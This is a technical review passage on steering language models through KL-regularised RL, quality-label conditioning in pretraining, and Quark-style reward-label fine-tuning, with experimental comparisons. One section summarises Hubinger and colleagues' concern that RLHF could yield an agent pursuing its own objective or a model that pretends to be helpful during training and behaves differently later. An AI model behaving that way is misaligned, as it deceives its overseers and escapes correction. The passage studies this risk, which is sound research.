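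The GDC experiments covered ten tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. In six of them, every text had to meet a condition, such as getting a positive rating from a sentiment classifier or containing the word "amazing", which appeared in about one in 10,000 texts from the base model. The other four set target frequencies, and only GDC was tested on those. On the first six, plain reward maximisation met the conditions quickly but moved the model far from the base model, and its samples lost much of their variety. Adding Ziegler and colleagues' KL penalty limited how far the model moved, but variety still fell and training was unstable. GDC stayed closer to the base model and kept more variety.

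But GDC's weights are noisy, so an improved version called GDC++ subtracts a constant from them to make training more stable. With 256 samples per update, GDC++ needed a million samples before half of its texts contained "amazing". The original version never reached half with updates of that size.

These results support the claim that distribution matching can work without RL, but they are weaker evidence about the direction of the divergence. One measure was distance from GDC's target, but the KL-penalised model had a different optimum, which depended on β. With a reward of 1 for using "amazing", a perfectly trained KL-penalised model would use the word in half its texts only if β were about 0.11. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from their targets.

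Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, separated these two factors better. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Their target was the filtered model, which keeps only the correct proofs, in their original proportions. They trained models to match this target using a family of divergences with a setting α, where 0 gives forward KL and 1 gives reverse KL. For comparison, they trained a model with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. After training on about 10,000 problems, each model attempted each of 200 new problems 256 times.

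| Training method | Problems that became easy (at least 80% of attempts correct) | Solved before training, unsolved after | Unsolved before training, solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 81 | 24 | 3 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.999 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |

The last two rows have the same target, so their difference supports Kruszewski and colleagues' view that the choice of divergence causes the loss of variety. But GRPO with a penalty also minimises a reverse KL, and with β at 0.1 it lost only three problems. A large enough penalty seems to protect rare solutions about as well as changing the direction of the KL divergence does, and both lower accuracy on the first attempt. A few of these changes could be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may fail on the next 256. The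 study also covers only one task and one base model.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL, and replaces it with a comparison between the model and the target within each group of sampled responses. These groups can't include correct answers that the model no longer samples, so the method is better suited to preserving variety than to restoring it.

### When the target itself lacks variety

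GX-Chen and colleagues think the trouble often starts with the target. Dividing one tilted probability by another cancels the normalising constant and leaves

$$\log\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)} = \log\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

With β at 0.001, reportedly a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by *e*<sup>100</sup>, which is more than 10<sup>43</sup>. Perfect training would therefore give very different probabilities to two answers of almost equal quality. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the base distribution does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a response with a probability of 10<sup>−43</sup> will never be sampled in practice.

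Correct answers that all receive a reward of 1 keep their base proportions whatever the value of β, as C and D did in the previous section. RL can therefore make a rare solution more common than a frequent one only if the rare solution has a higher reward. When C and D have their original rewards of 2 and 3, D becomes more common than C once β falls below 1/ln 3, or about 0.91.

Penalising the forward KL from the base distribution doesn't solve this either, because it doesn't turn training into forward-KL fitting. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes β*p*(*y*)/(Λ − *r*(*y*)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-response example with β = 1, D has a probability of 0.56, compared with 0.29 under the usual penalty, so the output is more concentrated. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also argues that neither direction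 of the KL penalty stops a model from settling on one strategy when correctness is the only reward.

In a small test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random integer, 1 or 2, and rewarded either answer equally. All but one of the ordinary KL-regularised runs ended up giving a single answer, in most cases 1, which the base model already favoured. The target distribution explains only part of this collapse, so the rest must come from training. Because both answers earn the same reward, the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. It therefore contains both answers unless the base model almost never wrote one of them, and it doesn't explain why any run settled on 2.

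The proposed remedy adds a bonus to the reward of every response above a quality threshold. The bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times rarer the response is, under the base model, than the most common good response. This makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum, and many runs then gave 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 under an ordinary RL algorithm to 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the forward penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is distinguishable from noise.

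The two groups also mean different things by diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the correct answers that the base model could already give, which the filtered distribution does by definition. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be likely, which means discarding the base model's information about which good answers are more natural. The choice depends on how far a developer trusts the reward alone as a measure of whether a response is good.

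### How far training stops from the optimum

The Lean results also give a rough idea of how far training can end from the tilted distribution. With a reward of 1 for a correct proof and β at 0.1, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct proof by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. A problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts should then be solved about 99% of the time. Of the 45 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, 34 stayed in that range after GRPO training with this penalty, and none became easy. The formula for the optimum would therefore have predicted the trained model's behaviour poorly. The test problems were new to the model, so the shortfall combines incomplete training with imperfect generalisation.

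Korbak and colleagues themselves acknowledge a gap between the Bayesian account and what happens during training. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why. Exact tilting does produce a similar pattern when the steering is weak. For small tilts, the gain in mean reward is approximately

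$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base distribution. In the four-response example, lowering β from 2 to 1 raises the KL divergence from 0.12 to 0.53, a factor of 4.3, and slightly more than doubles the gain, from 0.47 to 1.01. But this compares the optima for different values of β. Bai and colleagues observed the pattern over the course of training, and the identity says nothing about the path from the base model to the optimum.

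### RLHF as conditioning a predictive model

The identity gives the probabilities of responses at the optimum, but it doesn't determine how a network computes them, and two networks that agree on every training prompt may behave differently on new ones. Hubinger and colleagues' RLHF conditioning hypothesis goes further than the identity. It holds that RLHF produces a predictive model, which still predicts text but under some condition, such as that the writer is very helpful. They fear that RLHF could instead produce an agent that chooses its outputs to get high reward. Developers could make a predictive model safer by choosing the condition carefully, but an agent might keep pursuing its own objective whatever the condition was.

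Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". In its favour, training starts from a model that they think is already predictive, and a KL penalty, or pretraining data mixed into RLHF, encourages it to remain predictive. They also note that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger models mostly began with a higher true reward and otherwise responded to RLHF much as smaller ones did. This would be expected if RLHF updates a prior and larger models have better priors, although Hubinger and colleagues accept that other explanations may predict it too.

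Their main reason for doubt is that RLHF no longer rewards general prediction. To predict people, a model needs to represent how they pursue goals, and training for helpfulness could repurpose that ability to choose the model's own outputs while discarding its other predictive abilities. They also worry that RLHF has to store its condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies one from outside. A complicated condition might be harder to store than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward.

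Mode collapse is also evidence against the hypothesis, since exact conditioning would not make a model stop giving equally good answers. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reverse KL and think it may be useful for safety, because a model that spreads its probability widely sometimes writes things no human would. But they also see it as a sign that RLHF could differ from conditioning in other, more harmful ways.

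Even if the hypothesis is true, a developer may not know which condition the model has learned. A model conditioned on "This is a very helpful AI" and one conditioned on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same reward in training and behave differently later. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people to estimate the probability that a response has a given property and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward, since the identity treats rewards as log-probabilities. That would make the intended condition explicit, but the model could still learn another one that earns the same reward.

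## Experiments with quality labels in pretraining

RLHF leaves the condition implicit, but developers can make it explicit by labelling text from the start of training. The model then has to learn language and the labels at the same time, from limited data.

### Labelling each sentence as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount scaling laws recommend for that size. They wanted the models to avoid toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks PEP8, the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. The researchers put the control token "good" before those that met a cut-off and "bad" before the rest. Labelling each sentence worked much better than CTRL's method of labelling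 whole documents.

The preferences reflected human judgments only indirectly. Detoxify, the toxicity scorer, is a classifier trained on comments that people had rated, while the other two scorers relied largely on fixed rules.

Korbak and colleagues compared labelling with standard training and four other uses of the same scores. Filtering discarded documents with a low average score and repeated the rest until the model had seen the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the tokens in low-scoring sentences. Reward-weighted regression weighted each sentence's training loss by exp(reward/β), and advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting a predicted reward from the actual one.

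Detoxify gave samples from the standard model an average toxicity probability of 0.0141. The labelled model's average was 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much, and it fell throughout training with no clear sign of levelling off. But the same scorers supplied both the training labels and the test results. If Detoxify wrongly rates a toxic sentence as clean, that sentence is labelled "good" in training and counts as clean in the test. The drop therefore shows that the model learned Detoxify's ratings, as Bayes' rule predicts, and human readers might see a smaller improvement.

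Reward-weighted regression reduced toxicity only slightly and made the model noticeably less capable, even though its optimum on this text is an exponential tilting of the kind derived earlier. The toxicity reward runs from −1 to 0, so with β at 1, a sentence that is certainly toxic would still have 37% of the weight of a clean one. A smaller β would lower that weight further, but fewer sentences would then have much influence on training. Labels avoid this trade-off because every sentence keeps its full weight.

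Korbak and colleagues measured capability by estimating the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, using text that GPT-3 had written. In all three tasks, no other method beat labelling on both this measure and the misalignment score. Every other method was beaten on both in at least one task. Filtering produced cleaner Python than labelling did, but it reduced capability more than any other method on the Python and personal information tasks. The labelled models were slightly more accurate than the standard ones at predicting the last word of a passage. They also came closest to the standard models' results on GLUE, a set of text-classification tasks, after further training on each task.

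The exception was HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short programs that software then runs. When the model had 100 attempts at each problem, only filtering matched standard training, and labelling did no better than the reward-weighted methods. Code can get a good PEP8 score, which measures tidiness, and still give the wrong answer. Labelling also slightly reduced the variety of words across samples, but it didn't cause the collapse that pure reward maximisation can produce.

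The labelled models were more resistant to prompts meant to draw out bad text. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, wrote the prompts, and each round used successful ones as examples for writing 20 more. After ten rounds, the labelled models' average scores for toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than the standard models', but they were still rising. The model has also learned the bad sentences, and an adversarial prompt can make them likely enough to appear despite the label. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method against prompts meant to draw out toxic text and the least robust against those meant to draw out personal information.

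### Labelling against filtering

Labelling can beat filtering in practice because a network with limited data also learns from bad text. An abusive forum post still contains grammar, facts and examples of how one sentence follows from another, all of which a filter discards. With labels, the network learns from the post and also learns that such sentences follow the token "bad", so it is less likely to write them after "good".

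The comparison by Korbak and colleagues doesn't completely isolate this effect. Their filter removed whole documents, while their labels marked single sentences, so filtering could remove a long article for one insult when labelling would have kept the rest of it useful. Some of labelling's advantage may come from working at the sentence level.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, made at NVIDIA. The researchers continued training a partly trained model with 7.5 billion parameters on Crane Math, a collection of 5.9 billion tokens that a judge model had sorted into five quality levels. One run used only the top level, another the top two and a third the top three. All of the text kept its labels, so the runs differed only in how much lower-quality text they included. At the same compute, including more levels gave better results on two mathematics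 tests. The model trained on the top level alone began to get worse after about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, probably because it repeated too few documents too often. Keeping only the best text might do better where such text is plentiful.

Filtering can also weaken safety training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on raw web text and another only on text with the best safety score. Both then received the same safety training, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can undo some of that training. Afterwards, the model pretrained on raw text complied with harmful requests 38.8% of the time, and the model pretrained on filtered text complied 43.8% of the time. Maini and colleagues argue that this happens because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

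### Labels from the start or only at the end

Most developers add preferences after pretraining. To test whether timing matters, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and introduced labels for the rest, using the same text in the same order. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels for the last half, and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth (lower is better). Under hostile prompting, the model with labels from the start took ten rounds to reach the score that a model with late labels had after one.

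Korbak and colleagues describe late labelling as learning bad behaviour and then trying to unlearn it. But the models labelled late also saw fewer labels, so the experiment varied the amount of feedback along with its timing. A fairer test of timing would label the same number of tokens early in one run and late in another. The comparison also leaves out RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but dropped it because their results were worse than with supervised fine-tuning, so the study cannot show that labels in pretraining beat well-tuned RLHF.

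The advantage of early labels might be limited to small models, and there is little evidence from large released ones. Korbak and colleagues cite the technical report for Google's PaLM 2 (2023) as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. They give no figures, so the citation supports the feasibility of the method in a commercial model but provides little information about the size of the effect. It also suggests that developers don't need to score their whole corpus.

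### Harmfulness tags and Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues instead put the label in the middle of the text, so the model learns to predict when a label is coming as well as what follows it. They used two classifiers to give each passage a safety score from 0 to 5 and kept the higher, more cautious score. They then inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" only in passages identified as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of each passage's length.

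That prediction works as a prefix value without a separate classifier. For a perfect predictor, the probability that the next token is a tag equals 5% of the probability that the passage is unsafe, given the text so far, so a tag probability of 0.01 means a 20% chance that the passage is unsafe.

Safe Beam Search uses these probabilities while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial responses, extends each by one token in several ways, and retains the most probable extensions. Safe Beam Search first checks how likely a tag would be after each extension, discards the half most likely to be followed by one, and then keeps the most probable extensions from the rest.

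The absence of tags complicates the estimate, because an unsafe passage would go 100 tokens without one only about 0.6% of the time. A perfect predictor would therefore become steadily more confident that its own untagged text is safe. This lowers the estimate for every extension but doesn't change their order, because all extensions have the same length at each step. A more serious limitation is that the search always keeps half of the extensions, so if they are all harmful, it will still choose one of the less harmful ones. It also favours the most probable remaining text, so it doesn't sample from the reweighted distribution.

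Tags were only one part of the training recipe. Maini and colleagues measured its effects step by step, again after the harmless fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education texts | 20.0% |
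| The full recipe, with harmfulness tags | about 8% |

The last step is large, but the ablations do not show how much of it comes from the tags and how much from Safe Beam Search. In a separate comparison, the compliance rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with standard pretraining and tags added only during instruction tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that tags have to be present from the beginning. But if "standard pretraining" means raw web text, as it does elsewhere in their paper, the two models also differed in the rewritten texts, refusals and moral education. Compared with matching models without tags, late tags lowered the rate by about 9 points, from 38.8%, and early tags lowered it by about 12 points, from 20.0%. Early tags still have the larger proportional effect, but the gap is much smaller than the 8% and 30% figures suggest.

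Average scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% as the training data changed. That comparison doesn't include the tagged model, so it cannot show whether tags affected general ability.

### Quality scores and critiques from a judge model

Cui and colleagues asked whether labels could make a model better at mathematics, programming and general knowledge, as well as help it avoid toxicity and personal information. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B rate each document's writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then give an overall score from 1 to 5 and write a short critique. Before training, they put either a label from "low" to "high" or the critique at the start of the document.

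In the main experiment, Cui and colleagues trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on Dolmino, a mixture of about 106 billion tokens. They labelled only the Crane collections of mathematics and code, about 15% of the text. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 with standard training to 48.7 with labels. Scores rose from 35.8 to 50.2 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 42.2 to 53.9 on MATH, which uses competition problems. Nearly nine-tenths of the total gain came from the four mathematics and programming tests. The score on ARC-Challenge, a general test, fell by two points.

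Cui and colleagues also report that labelled training reached the same performance as standard training with up to 2.8 times less compute, including the cost of labelling. They use the usual approximations of six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token the judge processes:

$$\text{total} = 6\,N_{\text{model}}\,T_{\text{train}} + 2\,N_{\text{judge}}\,T_{\text{judge}}.$$

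Here *N* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of tokens. Training the 7.5-billion-parameter model takes 45 billion operations per token. The judge has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so judging a token takes 6 billion operations counting only those parameters, or 60 billion counting all of them. With 15% of the text labelled, the judge would add roughly 2% or 20% to the computation for a single training pass, plus the computation needed to read its instructions and write its reasons. Even a 20% increase would leave a 2.8-fold saving largely intact. Labelling an entire corpus for one pass would be harder to justify.

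Cui and colleagues took existing 12-billion-parameter checkpoints and trained them on at most 34 billion more tokens of mathematics or code. The models had been trained on up to 18 trillion tokens in total, nearly all of them without labels.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-trillion-token checkpoint | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| With further standard training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
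| With further labelled training | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 18-trillion-token checkpoint | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| With further standard training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| With further labelled training | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

At 12 trillion tokens, labels helped on all four tests. At 18 trillion, the labelled model beat standard further training on three tests, but it improved on its starting checkpoint only on HumanEval. It scored below that checkpoint on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a second programming test, so the labels limited the damage from the extra data but did not prevent it.

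### The choice of label at test time

A user of these models has to choose which label to request. Cui and colleagues tried the available labels on the benchmarks and reported the best, and they describe no separate questions for choosing the label. They gave the standard model the same opportunity to benefit from a prefix. The next table shows how each label affected a model that trained first on 95 billion tokens without labels, then on Dolmino with the Crane collections labelled.

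| Model and label | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
| Labelled training, no label requested | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| "Low" | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| "Medium-low" | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| "Medium" | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| "Medium-high" | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
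| "High" | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

The search for the best label explains little of this average gain. Always using the label "high" would have given an average of 51.7, which is 4.9 points above standard training. The table also shows that the two models have the same average without a label, so the gain depends on giving the model a label.

Asking for the highest quality helped little on code. When Cui and colleagues trained only on Swallow Code, a collection of programs, asking for "high" gave 36.0 on HumanEval, against 35.6 for standard training. The reported gain of about nine points came from asking for "medium-low". Only about 3.5% of the collection had earned the top score, and requests for it led the model to import software libraries that the test environment lacked. The judge had scored the programs on criteria meant for prose, such as educational value. As with CTRL's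 star ratings, the label kept its original meaning, so asking for "high" did not mean asking for a program that runs.

The labels also caused failures on the original version of MBPP, where requesting any of them cut the score from 49.6 to 25.3 or less. With "high", 58% of the programs failed because they gave the function a more descriptive name than the one the test called. Cui and colleagues regard this as an artefact and supplied the function's first line in all their other MBPP evaluations. That is reasonable for measuring programming skill, but the original prompt already included the required name in an example. A programmer who asked for the function would have received code that didn't work with the rest of the program.

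Searching matters more for critiques because there are so many possible ones. For the Dolmino model, Cui and colleagues tried 50 candidates, from "High quality content" to detailed praise or criticism, and selected the best using the benchmarks. The model then averaged 55.7, compared with 53.1 for the one-word labels, and they credit the richer feedback. But the standard model, which had never trained on critiques, rose from 46.8 to 49.6 when given the same wider choice of prefixes. That 2.8-point gain is slightly larger than the 2.6-point difference between critiques and labels, so the results don't show that training on critiques works better than training on a single word.

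### When the model has to work without its label

A model trained with labels can come to depend on them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly. Each sequence began as one symbol, which rules expanded into longer strings over five levels. Each level had two possible sets of rules, so there were 32 possible grammars. Labels identified the sets used at the first one, three or five levels, and half of the training sequences had blanks instead of labels. At test time, the model had to complete a sequence grammatically from its first few tokens, without a label.

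| Levels revealed during training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain the failures by splitting the prediction into two steps. For a prompt *x*, a continuation *y* and a hidden label *j*,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(j \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, j).$$

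When no label is given, the model has to infer one from the prompt and then continue the text to match it. Training with visible labels gives the model good practice at matching a label but less at inferring one. For example, a model that usually sees "support desk" or "forum argument" before a message gets little practice at using the opening words to identify which kind of message it is. Once the message is long enough to make this obvious, the model's better ability to match the label can improve its continuation.

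To check this, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the hidden label from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five levels of labels. The gap between these models and the unlabelled one had largely closed by 50 or 100 tokens. The next-token losses fit the explanation less well. They were almost identical across all the models, even at the fifth position, where the loss was 0.8867 for the unlabelled model and 0.8866 for the fully labelled one. Worse inference of the label should raise that loss, so the improvement in the second step would have to offset the increase almost exactly.

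The warning applies mainly to detailed labels. Revealing one binary choice, about as much information as a "good" or "bad" label, made no measurable difference at five tokens. Revealing all five choices gave no clear advantage at any length. The problem arises only when the label is missing, so a user who always requests "good" avoids it.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found a similar dependence in real text and a simple remedy. They put each web page's domain name before its text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with domain names throughout averaged 50.3 on ten tests when the prompts left them out, compared with 55.7 for standard training. Using plain text for the final 10% of training raised the average to 56.7, which standard training needed 50% more data to match. Mixing in 10% plain text from the start gave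 56.4, so most of the recovery came from including some plain text rather than from putting it last.

### Separating the label from the judge

A domain name identifies a text's source and only indirectly indicates its quality. Gao and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, so documents from the same site still shared a label, but the label had no meaning. The average was again 56.7. Marking which documents belong together seems to be enough for this gain. The real names were still useful for steering. On a test of common sense, using a trivia site's address gave a score 7.3 points higher than using the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address reduced toxicity, though by less in the model trained without addresses.

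Grouping may also account for some of NVIDIA's results. When only the Crane collections carry labels, any label marks the text as curated mathematics or code. MBPP scores fit this explanation, since "low" raised them as much as "medium-low" did. When Cui and colleagues labelled every document in Dolmino, so a label no longer identified the source, the average was almost the same, at 53.2. But GSM8K supplied three-quarters of the gain, and Dolmino contains that test's training questions. Across the other seven tests, labelling everything added 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 for labelling only the Crane collections. Cui and colleagues offer another explanation, that the judge's scores are less reliable on ordinary web pages.

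In the results on Crane Math alone, the model had learned a real difference in quality from the labels. Asking for "high" gave a score of 48.5 on MATH and asking for "low" gave 34.4, compared with 38.9 for standard training. Grouping cannot explain these results because every document had a label.

That difference came from the judge, a stronger model that had already learned a good deal of mathematics. Standard training used none of the judge's knowledge. A one-word label with five possible values carries at most 2.3 bits of information per document, so the model cannot have learned mathematics directly from the labels, but it could learn which solutions the judge considered sound. With critiques, the model also trains on whole sentences written by the judge, so it is harder to separate learning mathematics from the judge's text from learning which solutions the judge considered sound.

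Replacing only the judge would show how much the results depend on it. Cui and colleagues came closest to this test in fine-tuning, where they had the same judge compare documents in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. The average rose from 45.4 to 46.1, compared with 43.7 without labels. For pretraining, they used one judge and one set of criteria, so the 5.6-point gain when training from scratch reflects the combined effect of that judge and the labels.

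## Experiments with reward labels in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the model can write the samples that are labeled, whereas pretraining uses text that people or other models have already written. A scorer labels the samples, the model trains on them with their labels, and the improved model writes the next batch. Repeating this cycle can steer a model much further than a single round of conditioning.

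### How Quark's loop works

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 large on its own continuations of a set of prompts. A scorer gave each continuation a reward. *Quark* then sorted the continuations by reward, split them into five equal groups, or quantiles, and gave each quantile its own control token. The model was trained to predict every continuation after its quantile's token, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original GPT-2. It then generated new continuations after the top quantile's token. *Quark* added these to the collection, sorted everything again and resumed training. At test time, the model always received the top token.

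In the main experiment, the reward came from Perspective API, a Google service that scores how rude or disrespectful a text is. Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text, then tested on 10,000 nontoxic prompts. The model wrote 25 continuations of each test prompt, and the main measure was the score of the most toxic one, averaged over prompts. They compared Quark with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used to train a much larger model on human feedback. Both methods used a KL penalty.

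| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The last column measures variety as the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words relative to the length of the text. Quark's text was slightly less toxic than PPO's and closer to GPT-2's in fluency, with the same loss of variety. Quark also beat GeDi and DExperts, two methods that steer during decoding.

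Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the table mainly measures how well each method lowered Perspective's toxicity scores. Human readers saw less difference between the methods. On prompts from the same collection, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's 12% of the time and more toxic 12% of the time. On story-writing prompts, they judged it less toxic 15% of the time and more toxic 8% of the time. The models are tiny by current standards, but the experiments showed that repeated conditional training could compete with reinforcement learning.

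Quark also worked for steering sentiment. After negative prompts chosen because GPT-2 never continued them positively, Quark's continuations were positive 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO. Unlikelihood training was better than Quark at reducing repetitive text, but combining the two worked best, with an overall human rating of 3.87, compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood training alone and 2.77 for Quark alone.

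Lu and colleagues also tried training on the top quantile alone, a form of filtering. Average maximum toxicity on a validation set fell from 0.194 to 0.115, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Since labelling and filtering have the same optimum, the difference must come from how the network learned. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting. Filtering probably made overfitting worse because every update used the top quantile, whereas normal training used it in only a fifth of updates.

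### How the KL penalty changes the target

Quark's penalty moves the optimum of training away from the exact Bayes posterior. For a quantile token $r_k$ and a given text so far, the training objective rewards the model *q* for predicting two things: the next token in samples from that quantile, and, with weight β, the next token that the original model *p*₀ would have chosen. The best compromise is a weighted average,

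$$q(y_t) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k) + \beta\, p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{1+\beta}.$$

Lu and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the original model contributes 1/21 of Quark's optimal distribution. If no text in the top quantile used a certain insult at some point in a sentence, exact conditioning would give the insult zero probability there, while Quark's optimum would give it 1/21 of its original probability. That is small for one token, but an unwanted word could appear at many points in a response.

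The KL penalty helps define the target in KL-regularised RL, but in Quark the quantile token already defines a target, and the penalty pulls the model partway back to GPT-2. Removing the penalty had little practical effect at this setting, with toxicity falling from 0.194 to 0.192 and perplexity rising from 12.72 to 13.29.

The sorting has a larger effect on how strongly the token steers, because Quark ranks responses to all prompts together. If 60% of responses to a harmless prompt reach the top quantile, conditioning on that quantile's token can multiply the probability of any one response by at most 1.67. If only 2% of responses to a provocative prompt reach it, the limit is 50. The same token therefore steers most strongly on prompts where the original model does worst, which is useful for reducing toxicity. To steer equally strongly on every prompt, a developer would need to rank the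 responses to each prompt separately.

### What repetition does

Suppose the judge stays the same and each round trains only on text that the model from the last round wrote after the label "good". After one round, a request for "good" produces the base distribution multiplied by *p*(good | *x*, *y*) and rescaled. The next round starts from that distribution and multiplies by the same factor again. After *k* rounds,

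$$q_k(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{k}.$$

A guidance weight of *k* gives the same formula for whole responses as *k* rounds of repetition, but repetition trains the effect into the model. For a graded label, *k* rounds divide β by *k*. The table shows this for the four responses used earlier, which have rewards *r* of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and each get the label with probability exp(*r* − 3).

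| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.858 | 2.84 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 2.98 | 2.87 |

One round of exact conditioning changes the model conservatively, but five rounds bring it close to the collapse that pure reward maximisation produces. Repetition also compounds the judge's mistakes. If the judge approves of a bad response 90% of the time and a good one 60% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of the bad one over the good one by 1.5, and five rounds multiply them by about 7.6.

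With a fixed threshold, repeating the process has no effect after the first round. Every sample in the second round already meets the threshold, so the label provides no further information.

Quantiles behave differently because re-sorting the samples raises the reward needed to reach the top quantile. C and D together make up exactly the top fifth of the base distribution, so the first round gives the same result as the earlier cut-off of 2, with C at 0.75 and D at 0.25. If the next collection contains only samples from this new distribution, a quarter of them are D, which fills the whole top fifth, so after two rounds a request for the top quantile always produces D. When rewards vary continuously, three perfect rounds with five quantiles keep the best 1 in 125 of the original responses.

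Quark moves more slowly because it keeps the old samples. If the second collection were half old and half new, D would make up 15% of it. The top fifth would then contain all of D plus another 5% of the collection from C, so D would have a probability of 0.75. The meaning of the tokens also changes as the collection improves. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell over training in every quantile, including the worst.

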